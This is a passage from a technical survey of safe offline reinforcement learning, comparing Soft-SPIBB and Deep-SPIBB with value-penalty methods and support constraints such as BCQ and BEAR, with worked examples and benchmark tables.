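|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 to action 4 | 0.707 + 0.5 = 1.207 | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.300 |
| Action 2 to action 4 | 0.354 + 0.5 = 0.854 | 0.093 | 0.079 | 0.186 |

Action 4 receives the probability both times because it offers the most gain per unit of uncertainty. When the probability comes from action 1, this ratio is 3/0.5 = 6 for action 4, 4.9 for action 3 and 2.8 for action 2. The next table compares the resulting policy with those from the other rules. The last column gives each policy's value if action 4 looked good in its four records only by chance and is really worth 0.

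| Rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Estimated value | Value if action 4 is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| SPIBB, threshold 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Soft-SPIBB, budget 0.2 | 0 | 0.307 | 0.3 | 0.393 | 3.09 | 1.51 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 0 |

Soft-SPIBB nearly doubles the probability of action 4, which has only four records. SPIBB would never do this. If the other estimates are right, SPIBB beats the baseline by 0.4 whatever action 4 is worth, because it takes that action as often as the baseline does. Soft-SPIBB falls below the baseline if action 4 is worth less than about 1.5, and its estimated value in this example is only 0.09 higher than SPIBB's. Soft-SPIBB is more useful in states where fewer than two actions reach the threshold, because SPIBB cannot change the policy there.

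The approximation is not always optimal. If action 1 had a single record, its uncertainty would be 1, and the algorithm would still begin by taking all of its probability, for a final value of 3.02. Taking probability only from action 2 would give 3.07. The approximate step can also make the algorithm cycle between policies, so Nadjahi and colleagues accept a new policy in a state only if its estimated value is at least as high as the old one's.

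Both versions ran on randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions, over more than 100,000 runs. The exact version did slightly better on average but slightly worse in its worst runs, which did not justify the extra computing time. The approximate version beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs, even though the baseline was already close to optimal.

A variant in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* counts only increases in probability against the budget, so lowering the probability of an uncertain action uses none of it. In the example, half the budget ($\epsilon = 0.1$) then gives action 4 a probability of 0.4, about the same as before. The variant has no safety guarantee, but it did best of all the SPIBB algorithms on two finite benchmarks with 10,000 runs each. These were the random problems and Wet Chicken, in which the reward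 increases as a boat drifts closer to a waterfall, but the boat has to start again if it goes over.

### Soft-SPIBB-DQN on the helicopter

The neural version, Soft-SPIBB-DQN, computes the next-state value under the soft-constrained policy $\pi$:

$$y_j = r_j + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s'_j)\, Q(s'_j,a')$$

When the example state is the next state, it contributes 3.09 to the target before discounting. If the estimate for action 4 is too high by 5, that contribution is too high by 0.393 × 5 = 1.96, compared with 1 for SPIBB-DQN and 5 for DQN.

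Nadjahi and colleagues ran the algorithm on the helicopter task with $u = 1/\sqrt{\tilde N}$ and the same distance-based pseudo-counts as SPIBB-DQN. They again did 300 runs per setting, using 20 datasets. Training took about 50 per cent longer than for SPIBB-DQN. The table gives the mean score and the 10%-CVaR at each algorithm's best setting. The baseline had a mean score of 2.30 and a 10%-CVaR of 1.59.

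| Transitions | SPIBB-DQN | Soft-SPIBB-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.74 / 1.91 | 2.72 / 1.88 |
| 3,000 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 3.23 / 2.38 |
| 6,000 | 3.30 / 2.41 | 3.39 / 2.54 |
| 10,000 | 3.39 / 2.46 | 3.61 / 2.69 |

Soft-SPIBB-DQN and SPIBB-DQN perform equally well on the smaller datasets. But with 10,000 transitions, Soft-SPIBB-DQN improves on the baseline by 1.31 points and SPIBB-DQN by 1.09, and the soft version's worst runs are better by a similar margin.

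Simão and colleagues give stronger evidence, because they trained each algorithm on 1,000 different datasets of each size. They also repeated the experiment with a neural clone of the baseline instead of its true probabilities. Each cell shows the share of runs that beat the true baseline's average of 2.27, then the mean score, then the score that 99 per cent of runs exceeded.

| Baseline used in training | Transitions | SPIBB-DQN | Soft-SPIBB-DQN |
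|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 3,000 | 92.8% / 2.85 / 1.90 | 99.0% / 2.99 / 2.31 |
| True probabilities | 10,000 | 99.2% / 3.34 / 2.39 | 100% / 3.54 / 2.82 |
| Neural clone | 3,000 | 58.2% / 2.29 / 1.43 | 76.0% / 2.48 / 1.71 |
| Neural clone | 10,000 | 97.3% / 2.97 / 2.15 | 99.6% / 3.30 / 2.47 |

In this larger experiment, Soft-SPIBB-DQN is clearly safer with 3,000 transitions too. The difference is widest when the baseline is an estimate. With the poorer clone that Simão and colleagues built from pseudo-counts, the share of successful runs at 3,000 transitions was 51.4 per cent for the hard rule and 78.5 per cent for the soft one. This is probably because the hard rule copies the clone's mistakes wherever data are scarce, whereas the soft rule can use its error budget to move away from the worst of them.

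Both papers also found the soft version less sensitive to its setting, and the example state shows why. Lowering $N_\wedge$ from 5 to 4 raises the probability of action 4 from 0.2 to 0.9, whereas doubling $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it from 0.28 to 0.39, and doubling it again raises it to 0.63. Lower sensitivity matters offline, where the user cannot try several settings in the environment. Still, both papers started from settings that had done well in the simulator.

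### Deep-SPIBB

Soft-SPIBB-DQN still depends on a distance between states, which rules out images. Deep-SPIBB, the algorithm in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the soft constraint and learns everything else from the data:

1. **Clone the baseline.** The cloned policy $\beta(a|s)$ replaces the baseline's probabilities.
2. **Learn the uncertainty.** An ensemble estimates $u(s)$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{\beta(a|s)}$ gives $u(s,a)$.
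3. **Train the Q-network.** The target uses the policy that the greedy step finds with a training budget, $\epsilon_{train}$.
4. **Act.** The greedy step runs again on the finished Q-network, with an acting budget, $\epsilon_{eval}$.

Because of the division by $\sqrt{\beta(a|s)}$, moving towards an action uses more of the error budget when the clone gives that action a low probability. If the probability is 0.0001, the action's uncertainty is 100 times that of the state.

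The standard version uses the same budget for training and acting, while the generalised version lets the user set them separately. A large training budget lets uncertain estimates enter the targets, where they affect the values of all earlier states, whereas a large acting budget affects only the action the policy takes now.

The extreme settings help show how the algorithm differs from other methods. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare it with BCQ, which limits the policy to actions that have high enough probability under the clone, and with two methods that lower the estimated values instead. These are conservative Q-learning (CQL) and a penalty proportional to $u(s,a)$.

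| Algorithm | Most cautious setting | Least cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-SPIBB | copies the cloned baseline | greedy RL |
| BCQ | takes the clone's most likely action | greedy RL |
| CQL | takes the clone's most likely action | greedy RL |
| Uncertainty penalty | seeks the least uncertain states and actions | greedy RL |

At a third extreme, where $\epsilon_{train} = 0$ and the acting budget is positive, generalised deep-SPIBB becomes one-step reinforcement learning. The policy in the target is the clone, so the network learns the value of each action assuming the baseline is followed afterwards. The acting policy then uses those values to improve on the baseline once.

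### What one step of improvement gives up

One-step improvement is cautious because its targets never rely on the value of a policy that nobody has run. The baseline's value is the easiest to estimate because the data contain many examples of its behaviour. However, the method misses gains that need several changes in a row.

Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 1, or right to a second state. In the second state, the baseline takes an action worth 5 with probability 0.1 and an action worth 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, going right is worth 0.5 under the baseline, so the one-step policy goes left and earns 1. Repeated improvement first switches to the action worth 5 in the second state, then goes right and earns 5. But if the value of 5 is an estimate from two records with unusually high rewards, and the action is really worth 0, repeated improvement gives up a guaranteed reward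 of 1 and earns nothing, while the one-step policy still goes left and earns 1.

The better choice therefore depends on how accurate the uncertainty estimates are. On random finite problems with exact counts, Nadjahi and colleagues found that a one-step version of Soft-SPIBB was no safer than the full one and did worse on large datasets. On the Atari games *Seaquest* and *Pong*, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a low training budget with a higher acting budget, which is close to one-step improvement, generally worked best. They suggest that uncertainty estimates are worse in harder environments, which makes it riskier to pass values back from states that only appear familiar.

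### Value penalties

Penalty methods place no explicit limit on the policy. They lower the estimated value of uncertain actions and then let the algorithm maximise as usual. The general form, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues call pessimism, subtracts the uncertainty of the recorded pair from its target:

$$y_j = r_j + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s'_j)\,Q(s'_j,a') - \alpha\, u(s_j,a_j)$$

With $u = 1/\sqrt{\tilde N}$ and a greedy policy, this is RaMDP, and $\alpha$ is its penalty size $\kappa$. The main difference from a policy constraint is that the penalty becomes part of the value. An action that leads to unfamiliar states has a lower value even if the action is well known, so the policy can learn to avoid those states.

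*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* describes two other penalties for finite problems. R-MIN assigns the worst possible return to every state-action pair whose count does not exceed the threshold, so it is the counterpart of SPIBB's hard threshold. DUIPI propagates the variance of each estimate through the Bellman equation and subtracts a multiple of the resulting standard deviation. According to *UNIQ*, one method that learns a model of the environment also uses a hard threshold, ending a simulated episode with a very large penalty as soon as the predictions of its model ensemble differ too much.

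CQL lowers values without estimating uncertainty at all. It adds a term to the usual squared error for each recorded pair:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s_j,a)} - Q(s_j,a_j)\Big)$$

Reducing this term raises the value of the recorded action and lowers all values in proportion to the softmax of the Q-values. In the example state, the softmax gives the four actions weights of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, while their shares of the records are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Only action 4 has a weight above its share, so CQL lowers its value and raises the others. CQL therefore discourages actions that have high Q-values but make up a small share of the state's records. It would do the same with 20,000 records in these proportions as with 20, because only the shares matter.

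### Why a bad uncertainty estimate hurts a penalty more

Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that a policy constraint, unlike a penalty, has a safe setting. However poor the uncertainty estimates are, the user of deep-SPIBB can keep the policy close to the baseline by reducing the budget. A larger penalty makes the policy depend more on the estimates. In the limit, the policy minimizes estimated uncertainty regardless of reward, so it favors states and actions whose uncertainty is underestimated.

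In the example state, suppose each penalty is subtracted directly from the action's Q-value. With correct uncertainties, the penalised policy puts all its probability on action 4 for any $\alpha$ below 10.9, on action 3 between 10.9 and 18.3, and on action 2 above 18.3. If the estimator instead treats action 4's four records as 11, the action's uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Action 4 then has both the highest Q-value and the lowest uncertainty, so the policy chooses it for every value of $\alpha$.

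With the same mistake, Soft-SPIBB at $\epsilon = 0.2$ gives action 4 a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.39. A smaller budget lowers that probability towards the baseline's 0.2.

This problem can occur even in a finite environment. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* found that DUIPI sometimes chose actions that never occurred in the data, because of the way it estimates transition probabilities. DUIPI performed much better when its penalty was combined with a policy constraint that set the probability of such actions to zero wherever possible.

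Penalties of the RaMDP type are also harder to set because $\alpha$ is in units of reward. If every reward is ten times as large, the same $\alpha$ has a tenth of the relative effect, while the soft constraint still allows the same policy. In the same paper's search for the best settings, the best RaMDP penalty was 0.05 on the random problems and 2 on Wet Chicken, a factor of 40, while the best budget for Soft-SPIBB changed only from 2 to 1.

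The argument has two weaknesses. First, deep-SPIBB falls back on a clone of the baseline, which may be worse than the baseline itself. On the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues' neural clone scored well below the policy it imitated. If the baseline's true probabilities are available, it is safer to use them in the constraint. Second, a safe setting helps only users who know when to use it, and a user with only a fixed dataset may not notice that the uncertainty estimates are bad.

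### Cartpole, Catch and Atari

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the argument in three settings where uncertainty is progressively harder to estimate. All algorithms used the same variant of DQN, and the penalty used the same uncertainty estimates as deep-SPIBB.

Cartpole has a state of a few numbers. Each dataset had 20,000 transitions, and the maximum return was 1,000. In Catch, a very small game, the input is an image, an episode lasts ten steps, and returns range from −1 to 1. Its datasets had only 2,000 transitions. In each environment, five kinds of policy collected the data:

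- a DQN agent of medium skill
- a mixture of five such agents
- a uniformly random policy
- an equal mixture of random and medium play
- an equal mixture of random and expert play

With ten random seeds for each kind, this gave 100 datasets. Generalised deep-SPIBB had a higher average than the penalty on all ten kinds of data, and standard deep-SPIBB did on nine. The generalised version was also the best algorithm overall on every kind except the mixture of medium agents in Catch, where BCQ and CQL did slightly better.

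The difference between the results on Cartpole and Catch fits the argument. On Cartpole, where uncertainty is easy to estimate, deep-SPIBB and the penalty both clearly outperformed BCQ and CQL, which use no uncertainty estimates. On Catch, the penalty's performance collapsed, while deep-SPIBB performed about as well as BCQ and CQL.

For Atari, the experimenters used a random 1 per cent of the trajectories in a public dataset, with three seeds per game. They scaled scores so that a random policy scores 0 and the cloned baseline scores 1. Deep-SPIBB consistently scored between 2 and 4, while scores with the penalty never reached 1. Deep-SPIBB was generally slightly better than BCQ and about as good as CQL. With good uncertainty estimates it should have beaten CQL, which does not distinguish states with many records from states with few. As in the *Seaquest* ablation, the state part of the uncertainty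 estimate may have contributed little.

These results support the claim that deep-SPIBB tolerates poor uncertainty estimates better than this penalty does, but they provide much less evidence about its safety. The paper reports averages and the variation between seeds but not CVaR, and three seeds would be far too few to measure it. For each algorithm, the paper reports the best of four settings, chosen by running the policies in the game, so the results do not show how often deep-SPIBB would fall below the baseline in practice.

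The comparison also uses a weak penalty. As in RaMDP-DQN, this penalty lowers only the targets of recorded state-action pairs, so an untried action can keep an inflated value. Stronger methods penalise the actions that the new policy would choose.

### Where penalties do well

When counts are accurate, penalty methods can compete with SPIBB. On the random finite problems, RaMDP and Basic RL had the highest average performance, although their worst runs fell below the baseline. Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found RaMDP as good as Soft-SPIBB when the uncertainty estimates were good and the penalty was carefully tuned.

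The strongest results for penalties come from continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as the forces on a robot's joints. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say it is not clear how to extend deep-SPIBB to these problems. Its greedy step needs a finite list of actions to rank.

Penalties have no such restriction, and most of the successful ones use an ensemble of Q-networks. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced PBRL, which subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its average. Unlike the penalty in the Atari experiments, this penalty applies to the action that the current policy would take next. PBRL also samples and penalises actions from outside the dataset. Ensemble disagreement is in units of reward, so the penalty scales with the rewards.

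A simpler approach, SAC-N, takes the lowest value among $K$ networks. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that shows why this works as a penalty. If the networks' values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is approximately

$$\mu - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K - \pi/8}{K - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\pi$ is the number 3.14. The penalty is about 0.6 standard deviations for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 2.3 for 64. It grows so slowly that a more cautious policy requires many more networks.

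*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) reduced the number of networks needed by up to 90 per cent with EDAC, which trains them to differ from one another. EDAC also needs no model of the behaviour policy, so errors in a cloned policy cannot affect it.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several of these methods on 15 D4RL datasets, which cover three simulated robots and five levels of data quality. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance. The table gives the average over all datasets and the results for one robot, a two-legged walker, at the lowest and highest data quality.

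| Algorithm | Average of 15 datasets | Walker, random data | Walker, expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 49.4 | 4.2 | 110.4 |
| CQL | 67.4 | 5.1 | 108.5 |
| EDAC, ten networks | 71.2 | 6.7 | 57.8 |
| PBRL | 74.4 | 8.1 | 108.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 83.6 | 21.3 | 112.7 |

The ensemble penalties have the best averages, partly because they can move far from a bad behaviour policy. An algorithm that stays close to a random policy cannot do much better than random. SPIBB methods share this limitation, but they are meant for cases where the baseline already works and the user wants to keep what it does well.

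On the expert data, EDAC shows the weakness that Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe. Its average was about half the expert's score, with a spread of 55.7 between runs, although staying close to the recorded behaviour is enough to score 110 on this dataset. Nguyen and colleagues, whose penalty is the strongest in this comparison, avoid this by also rewarding the policy for choosing recorded actions, which they report helps most on expert data.

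None of these comparisons includes a SPIBB method, and the deep-SPIBB experiments include no ensemble of Q-networks. The metrics also differ, since D4RL scores are averages over a few runs (four here), while SPIBB work before deep-SPIBB measured how often a new policy was worse than the old one. It is therefore unknown whether deep-SPIBB would still beat a penalty like PBRL's or EDAC's on Atari, or how such a penalty would do in the worst helicopter runs.

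### Research since deep-SPIBB

Recent work still mostly uses penalties, as does MSG, the independent-target method of Ghasemipour and colleagues. *UNIQ* varies the degree of caution by state according to ensemble disagreement. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more accurate model of the environment and still finds a proper uncertainty penalty crucial for robust training.

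*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) is an exception that uses no such penalty. It notes that the variance of a model ensemble reflects both noise in the environment and lack of data, so a penalty based on it can discourage well-sampled actions.

No one seems to have independently replicated deep-SPIBB or applied it since. *Deep SPI* (2025), which pursues safe policy improvement with learned world models, does not name it among earlier methods. The SPIBB successors by Engelen and colleagues and by Galesloot and colleagues use exact counts in finite problems and keep the hard threshold. The evidence for deep-SPIBB therefore still comes from a single set of experiments by the people who developed it, two of whom also developed the original SPIBB.

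## Choosing between baseline bootstrapping and support constraints such as BCQ and BEAR

Every SPIBB method needs an estimate of how much data there are for each action in each state. Support constraints limit the new policy to actions that the behaviour policy was reasonably likely to take, so they need only a model of the behaviour policy. The best-known examples are BCQ and BEAR, both from 2019.

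### Extrapolation error

BCQ and BEAR both aim to reduce extrapolation error. Fujimoto and colleagues define this as the error in a value estimate that comes from a mismatch between the dataset and the state-action pairs that the current policy visits. They give three causes:

- **Absent data.** The dataset has no records near the pair, so the network's estimate can be arbitrarily bad.
- **Model bias.** In a random environment, a few records can misrepresent how often each outcome occurs.
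- **Training mismatch.** The network fits common pairs most closely, so it can be inaccurate on recorded pairs that the new policy takes more often than the old one did.

In a finite problem, the error of a policy $\pi$ at a pair is $e(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \hat Q^\pi(s,a)$, where $\hat Q^\pi$ is the Q-function computed from the dataset. It satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

$$e(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(P(s'|s,a) - \hat P(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\hat Q^\pi(s',a')\Big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, e(s',a')$$

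The first term is the error in the transition probabilities, weighted by the value of each outcome. The second term carries errors from later state-action pairs back to earlier ones.

In a deterministic environment, a single record shows where an action leads, so a policy that takes only recorded actions has no extrapolation error. Fujimoto and colleagues use this to prove that tabular BCQ performs at least as well as the behaviour policy, provided that every recorded next state either ends the episode or has records of its own.

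The proof does not cover random environments, where one record of an action is not enough to estimate its value. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. In a quarter of datasets with two records of the action, both lead to the better state, so the estimate before discounting is 10 instead of 5. SPIBB counts records because of such errors, whereas BCQ only checks whether the data contain similar actions.

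Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated extrapolation error with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. They trained two DDPG agents at the same time on the same stored transitions from a simulated hopping robot. Only one controlled the robot, and the other did much worse in every trial. A third agent, trained on a million transitions from an expert, soon learned to take actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

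### BCQ

BCQ stands for batch-constrained deep Q-learning. Its original version handles continuous actions and uses four networks.

The first is a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model of the recorded actions. Its encoder compresses a recorded state and action into a short random vector, and its decoder reconstructs the action from the state and that vector. After training, the decoder can take a state and a new random vector and produce an action that resembles those recorded in similar states.

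The second is a perturbation network, which adjusts each sampled action by at most $\Phi$ in the direction that raises its Q-value. This lets the policy find slightly better actions without a huge number of samples. The other two are Q-networks. To act, BCQ draws ten actions from the generative model, adjusts them, and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

The training target also uses ten sampled and adjusted actions, $a_1$ to $a_{10}$:

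$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a_i}\Big[\lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + (1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\Big], \qquad \lambda = 0.75$$

Suppose the two networks' estimates are 10 and 4 for one action, and 6 and 6 for another. The first action has the higher mean, 7, but its weighted value is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5, so the target uses the second action's value of 6. BCQ therefore applies a small value penalty in addition to constraining actions.

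BCQ imitates the data when it samples one action and does not perturb it, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when the number of samples and the size of the perturbations are unlimited. On expert data, raising the perturbation limit $\Phi$ lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable.

BCQ can also remove noise from the behaviour policy. In one test, an expert took random actions 30 per cent of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did far better than this noisy policy after training on 100,000 of its transitions.

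### The discrete version

With a short list of actions, BCQ needs neither sampling nor perturbation. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, clone the behaviour policy and compare each action's probability $\beta(a|s)$ with that of the most likely action. The policy takes the best action whose relative probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

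$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \,:\, \beta(a|s)/\max_{\hat a}\beta(\hat a|s)\, > \,\tau} Q(s,a)$$

The training target takes its maximum over the same actions. At $\tau = 0$, the method is essentially DQN, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, only the most likely action remains. The benchmark used $\tau = 0.3$.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues tested discrete BCQ on datasets from nine Atari games, each with 10 million transitions from a partly trained DQN agent. It beat every other offline algorithm they tested in all nine games. In most games, however, it only matched the data-collecting agent run without exploration noise. They describe this result as closer to robust imitation than to true offline learning.

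They link the result to limited exploration in the data, but the threshold must also contribute. The agent chose at random in at most 20 per cent of steps. Even in a game with only two actions, the less preferred action would have a probability of at most 0.1, against 0.9 for the other, a ratio of 0.11. A perfectly accurate clone would therefore exclude every action taken only to explore, however well it turned out.

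The benchmark did not include SPIBB-DQN, because no implementation existed that could estimate pseudo-counts for images.

### BEAR

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue that BCQ stays too close to the behaviour policy. Their algorithm, BEAR, tries to match that policy's support (the actions it takes with reasonable probability) but not its density (how often it takes each one). If the data come from an almost uniformly random policy, matching the density produces another random policy, while matching the support lets the new policy choose the best action every time.

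Kumar and colleagues justify this choice with a bound on how far the learned values can end up from the optimal ones. For a set of permitted policies $\Pi$, it is

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right]$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the error of a single Bellman update, averaged over the states in the data for the worst permitted policy. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far permitted policies can move from the recorded states, and multiplies that error. $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures how much value is lost because the optimal policy may not be permitted. Permitting more policies raises $C$ and lowers $\alpha$. Permitting only the behaviour policy minimises $C$ but may exclude all the good policies.

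BEAR's theory permits every policy that gives zero probability to actions with $\beta(a|s) < \eta$, so the threshold $\eta$ controls the balance. Kumar and colleagues prove that

$$C(\Pi_\eta) \le C(\beta)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma\,(1-\eta)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\eta)}\right)$$

where $C(\beta)$ is the value for the behaviour policy alone and $f(\eta)$ is the frequency in the data of the rarest state that a permitted policy can reach. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a rarest state that makes up one thousandth of the data, the factor in brackets is about 89,000. The bound thus depends heavily on how rare the states are, which the algorithm doesn't check.

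In practice, BEAR replaces the threshold with a limit on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two samples. It compares a few actions $x$ from the new policy with a few actions $y$ from a model of the behaviour policy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = S_{xx} + S_{yy} - 2\,S_{xy}$$

$S_{xx}$ is the average similarity over all pairs of actions in the first sample, $S_{yy}$ is the same average for the second, and $S_{xy}$ is the average over pairs with one action from each. A kernel function measures the similarity, which is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With unlimited samples, the MMD is zero only if the two densities match, which is more than BEAR requires. But four or five samples show roughly where the actions lie and very little about how often each occurs. In simulations with ten or fewer samples, a normal distribution had a slightly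 higher MMD with itself than with a uniform distribution over the same range. A small-sample MMD therefore leaves the policy free to change the density, though this has only been observed empirically, not proven.

BEAR trains its policy to maximise the lowest value among several Q-networks while keeping the average MMD at or below 0.05. To act, it samples several actions from this policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

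Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on simulated robots, with a million transitions per dataset and five runs. It clearly beat BCQ on data from partly trained policies. On random data, BEAR exceeded the dataset's average return, while BCQ did poorly. On data from a near-optimal policy, BEAR matched that policy. Replacing the MMD constraint with one that matches densities gave worse results on two of three robots. But BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs, so its results also depend on when the user stops training.

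### How likely the action was and how much data there are

A support constraint depends on $\beta(a|s)$, the probability of the action given the state. SPIBB, which Kumar and colleagues describe as another support constraint, instead depends on $N(s,a)$, which is roughly that probability multiplied by the number of visits to the state. The table compares discrete BCQ at $\tau = 0.3$ with SPIBB at a threshold of 5. Its first row is action 4 in the four-action example state, and the last two rows assume a state with two actions.

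| Visits to the state | Share of visits with this action | Records of the action | Discrete BCQ | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 4 | permits | copies the baseline |
| 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | permits | optimises |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | bars | optimises |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | bars | copies the baseline |

In the example state, the most likely action has a probability of 0.4, so BCQ's cut-off is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Action 4 is above the cut-off, with a probability of 0.2, and has the highest Q-value, so BCQ always takes it, even though the data has only four records of it. BCQ would do the same with 4,000 records. SPIBB keeps the action's probability at 0.2 with four records but can raise it with 4,000.

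The third row shows the opposite mistake. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average reward over a thousand records has a standard error of only about 0.03. SPIBB can use this evidence to switch to the rare action, but BCQ can't, however good the action is, because the rare action's probability relative to the common action is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01.

Changing $\tau$ does not solve both problems. A threshold low enough to permit the rare action would also permit an action recorded only once in 50 visits to a state, where its relative probability is 1/49, or about 0.02.

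### What the policy does when data are scarce

The methods also differ in how they treat doubtful actions. SPIBB gives each doubtful action the same probability as the baseline does, so in a state with too few records it copies the baseline's whole distribution. In such a state, BCQ and BEAR still optimise among the actions they permit. Discrete BCQ always permits at least one action, because the cloned probabilities add up to 1 even in a state unlike anything in the dataset.

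Suppose a state has two actions, worth 0.5 and 0, which the baseline takes with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. BCQ permits both actions even with a perfect clone of the baseline, because the ratio of their probabilities is 0.33. If each action appears once in the data and rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the estimates rank the actions wrongly 36 per cent of the time. BCQ then earns 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 on average, while the baseline and SPIBB each earn 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The loss is small in one state, but it can add up over an episode that passes through many such states.

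One drawback of copying the baseline is that SPIBB also repeats any deliberate exploration noise wherever the random actions have too few records, whereas BCQ tends to remove it. This favours BCQ when the rare actions in the data are mostly noise, as in the test with the noisy expert. SPIBB makes more sense when the rare actions were chosen for good reasons, such as when a doctor gives an unusual treatment to an unusual patient.

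### Thresholding the joint density

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, propose a third kind of rule. They estimate the joint density $\hat\mu(s,a)$, which is the share of the whole dataset that consists of a given pair, and compare it with a threshold $b$. The training target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \zeta(s',a')\,Q(s',a'), \qquad \zeta(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat\mu(s,a) \ge b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

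In a finite problem with $n$ records, setting $b = 5/n$ gives the same test as a SPIBB threshold of 5, but a pair below the threshold has a value of zero instead of its estimated value. Liu and colleagues assume that returns are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible return. In a task with negative rewards, such as the helicopter, the user would have to shift the rewards or replace zero with the lowest possible return.

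They argue against BCQ and BEAR on the grounds that an action can be common in its state while the state itself is rare. They demonstrate this with a small problem called a combination lock, in which each episode has ten steps with two possible actions at each. The following numbers are an illustration added here. If the behaviour policy chooses at random, a particular sequence of ten actions occurs on average once in 1,024 episodes, or about twice in 2,000. Suppose those two records make the reward at the end of the sequence look too high by 8.

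- **BCQ and BEAR** permit every action, since each has a probability of 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the whole error of 8 reaches the first state.
- **SPIBB** with a threshold of 5 bootstraps the last two steps of the sequence, where the pairs have about two and four records. It halves the error at each of them, so an error of 2 reaches the first state.
- **The joint-density filter** sets the values of both steps to zero, so none of the error reaches the first state.

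In 100 runs of the lock, the tabular forms of BCQ and BEAR often failed to find the best policy. SPIBB was robust when it knew the behaviour policy, but it also did badly in a second small problem, where it had to estimate that policy from the data. For example, if a state has only one record, the estimate gives the recorded action a probability of 1, even if the baseline takes it once in a hundred visits, and SPIBB copies this error. In these problems, more data made the older methods worse at first, because rare events began to appear in the dataset. The methods recovered only with very large samples.

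The advantage was smaller on CartPole, which Liu and colleagues divided into 10,000 discrete states. With 10,000 transitions and ten runs per setting, their method tied with SPIBB, the best of the older algorithms, for most thresholds and levels of exploration. It outperformed SPIBB only with its best threshold, which the researchers found by running the policies.

For continuous actions, one extension of BCQ adds only a second VAE, which scores how familiar each state is. The target leaves out the value of next states in the least familiar 2 per cent. On a hopping robot with 100,000 noisy transitions, plain BCQ learned a good policy and then lost it as training went on, while the filtered version kept its gains. This is good evidence that BCQ lacks a check on the state, although it comes from one robot and five runs. The filter is also much weaker than a count threshold, because it catches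 outliers but not states with only a few records.

The filter doesn't replace a baseline, because when every action in a state falls below the threshold, all the filtered values are zero and can't be used to rank the actions. SPIBB can still follow the baseline in that state.

### Proximal and uncertainty-aware methods

Buckman and colleagues divide cautious offline algorithms into two families. Uncertainty-aware methods subtract a penalty that shrinks as data accumulate. Proximal methods penalise any departure from the policy seen in the data, by an amount that depends only on the size of the departure. For rewards between 0 and 1, their proximal penalty in a state is

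$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \frac12 \sum_a \big|\pi(a|s) - \beta(a|s)\big|$$

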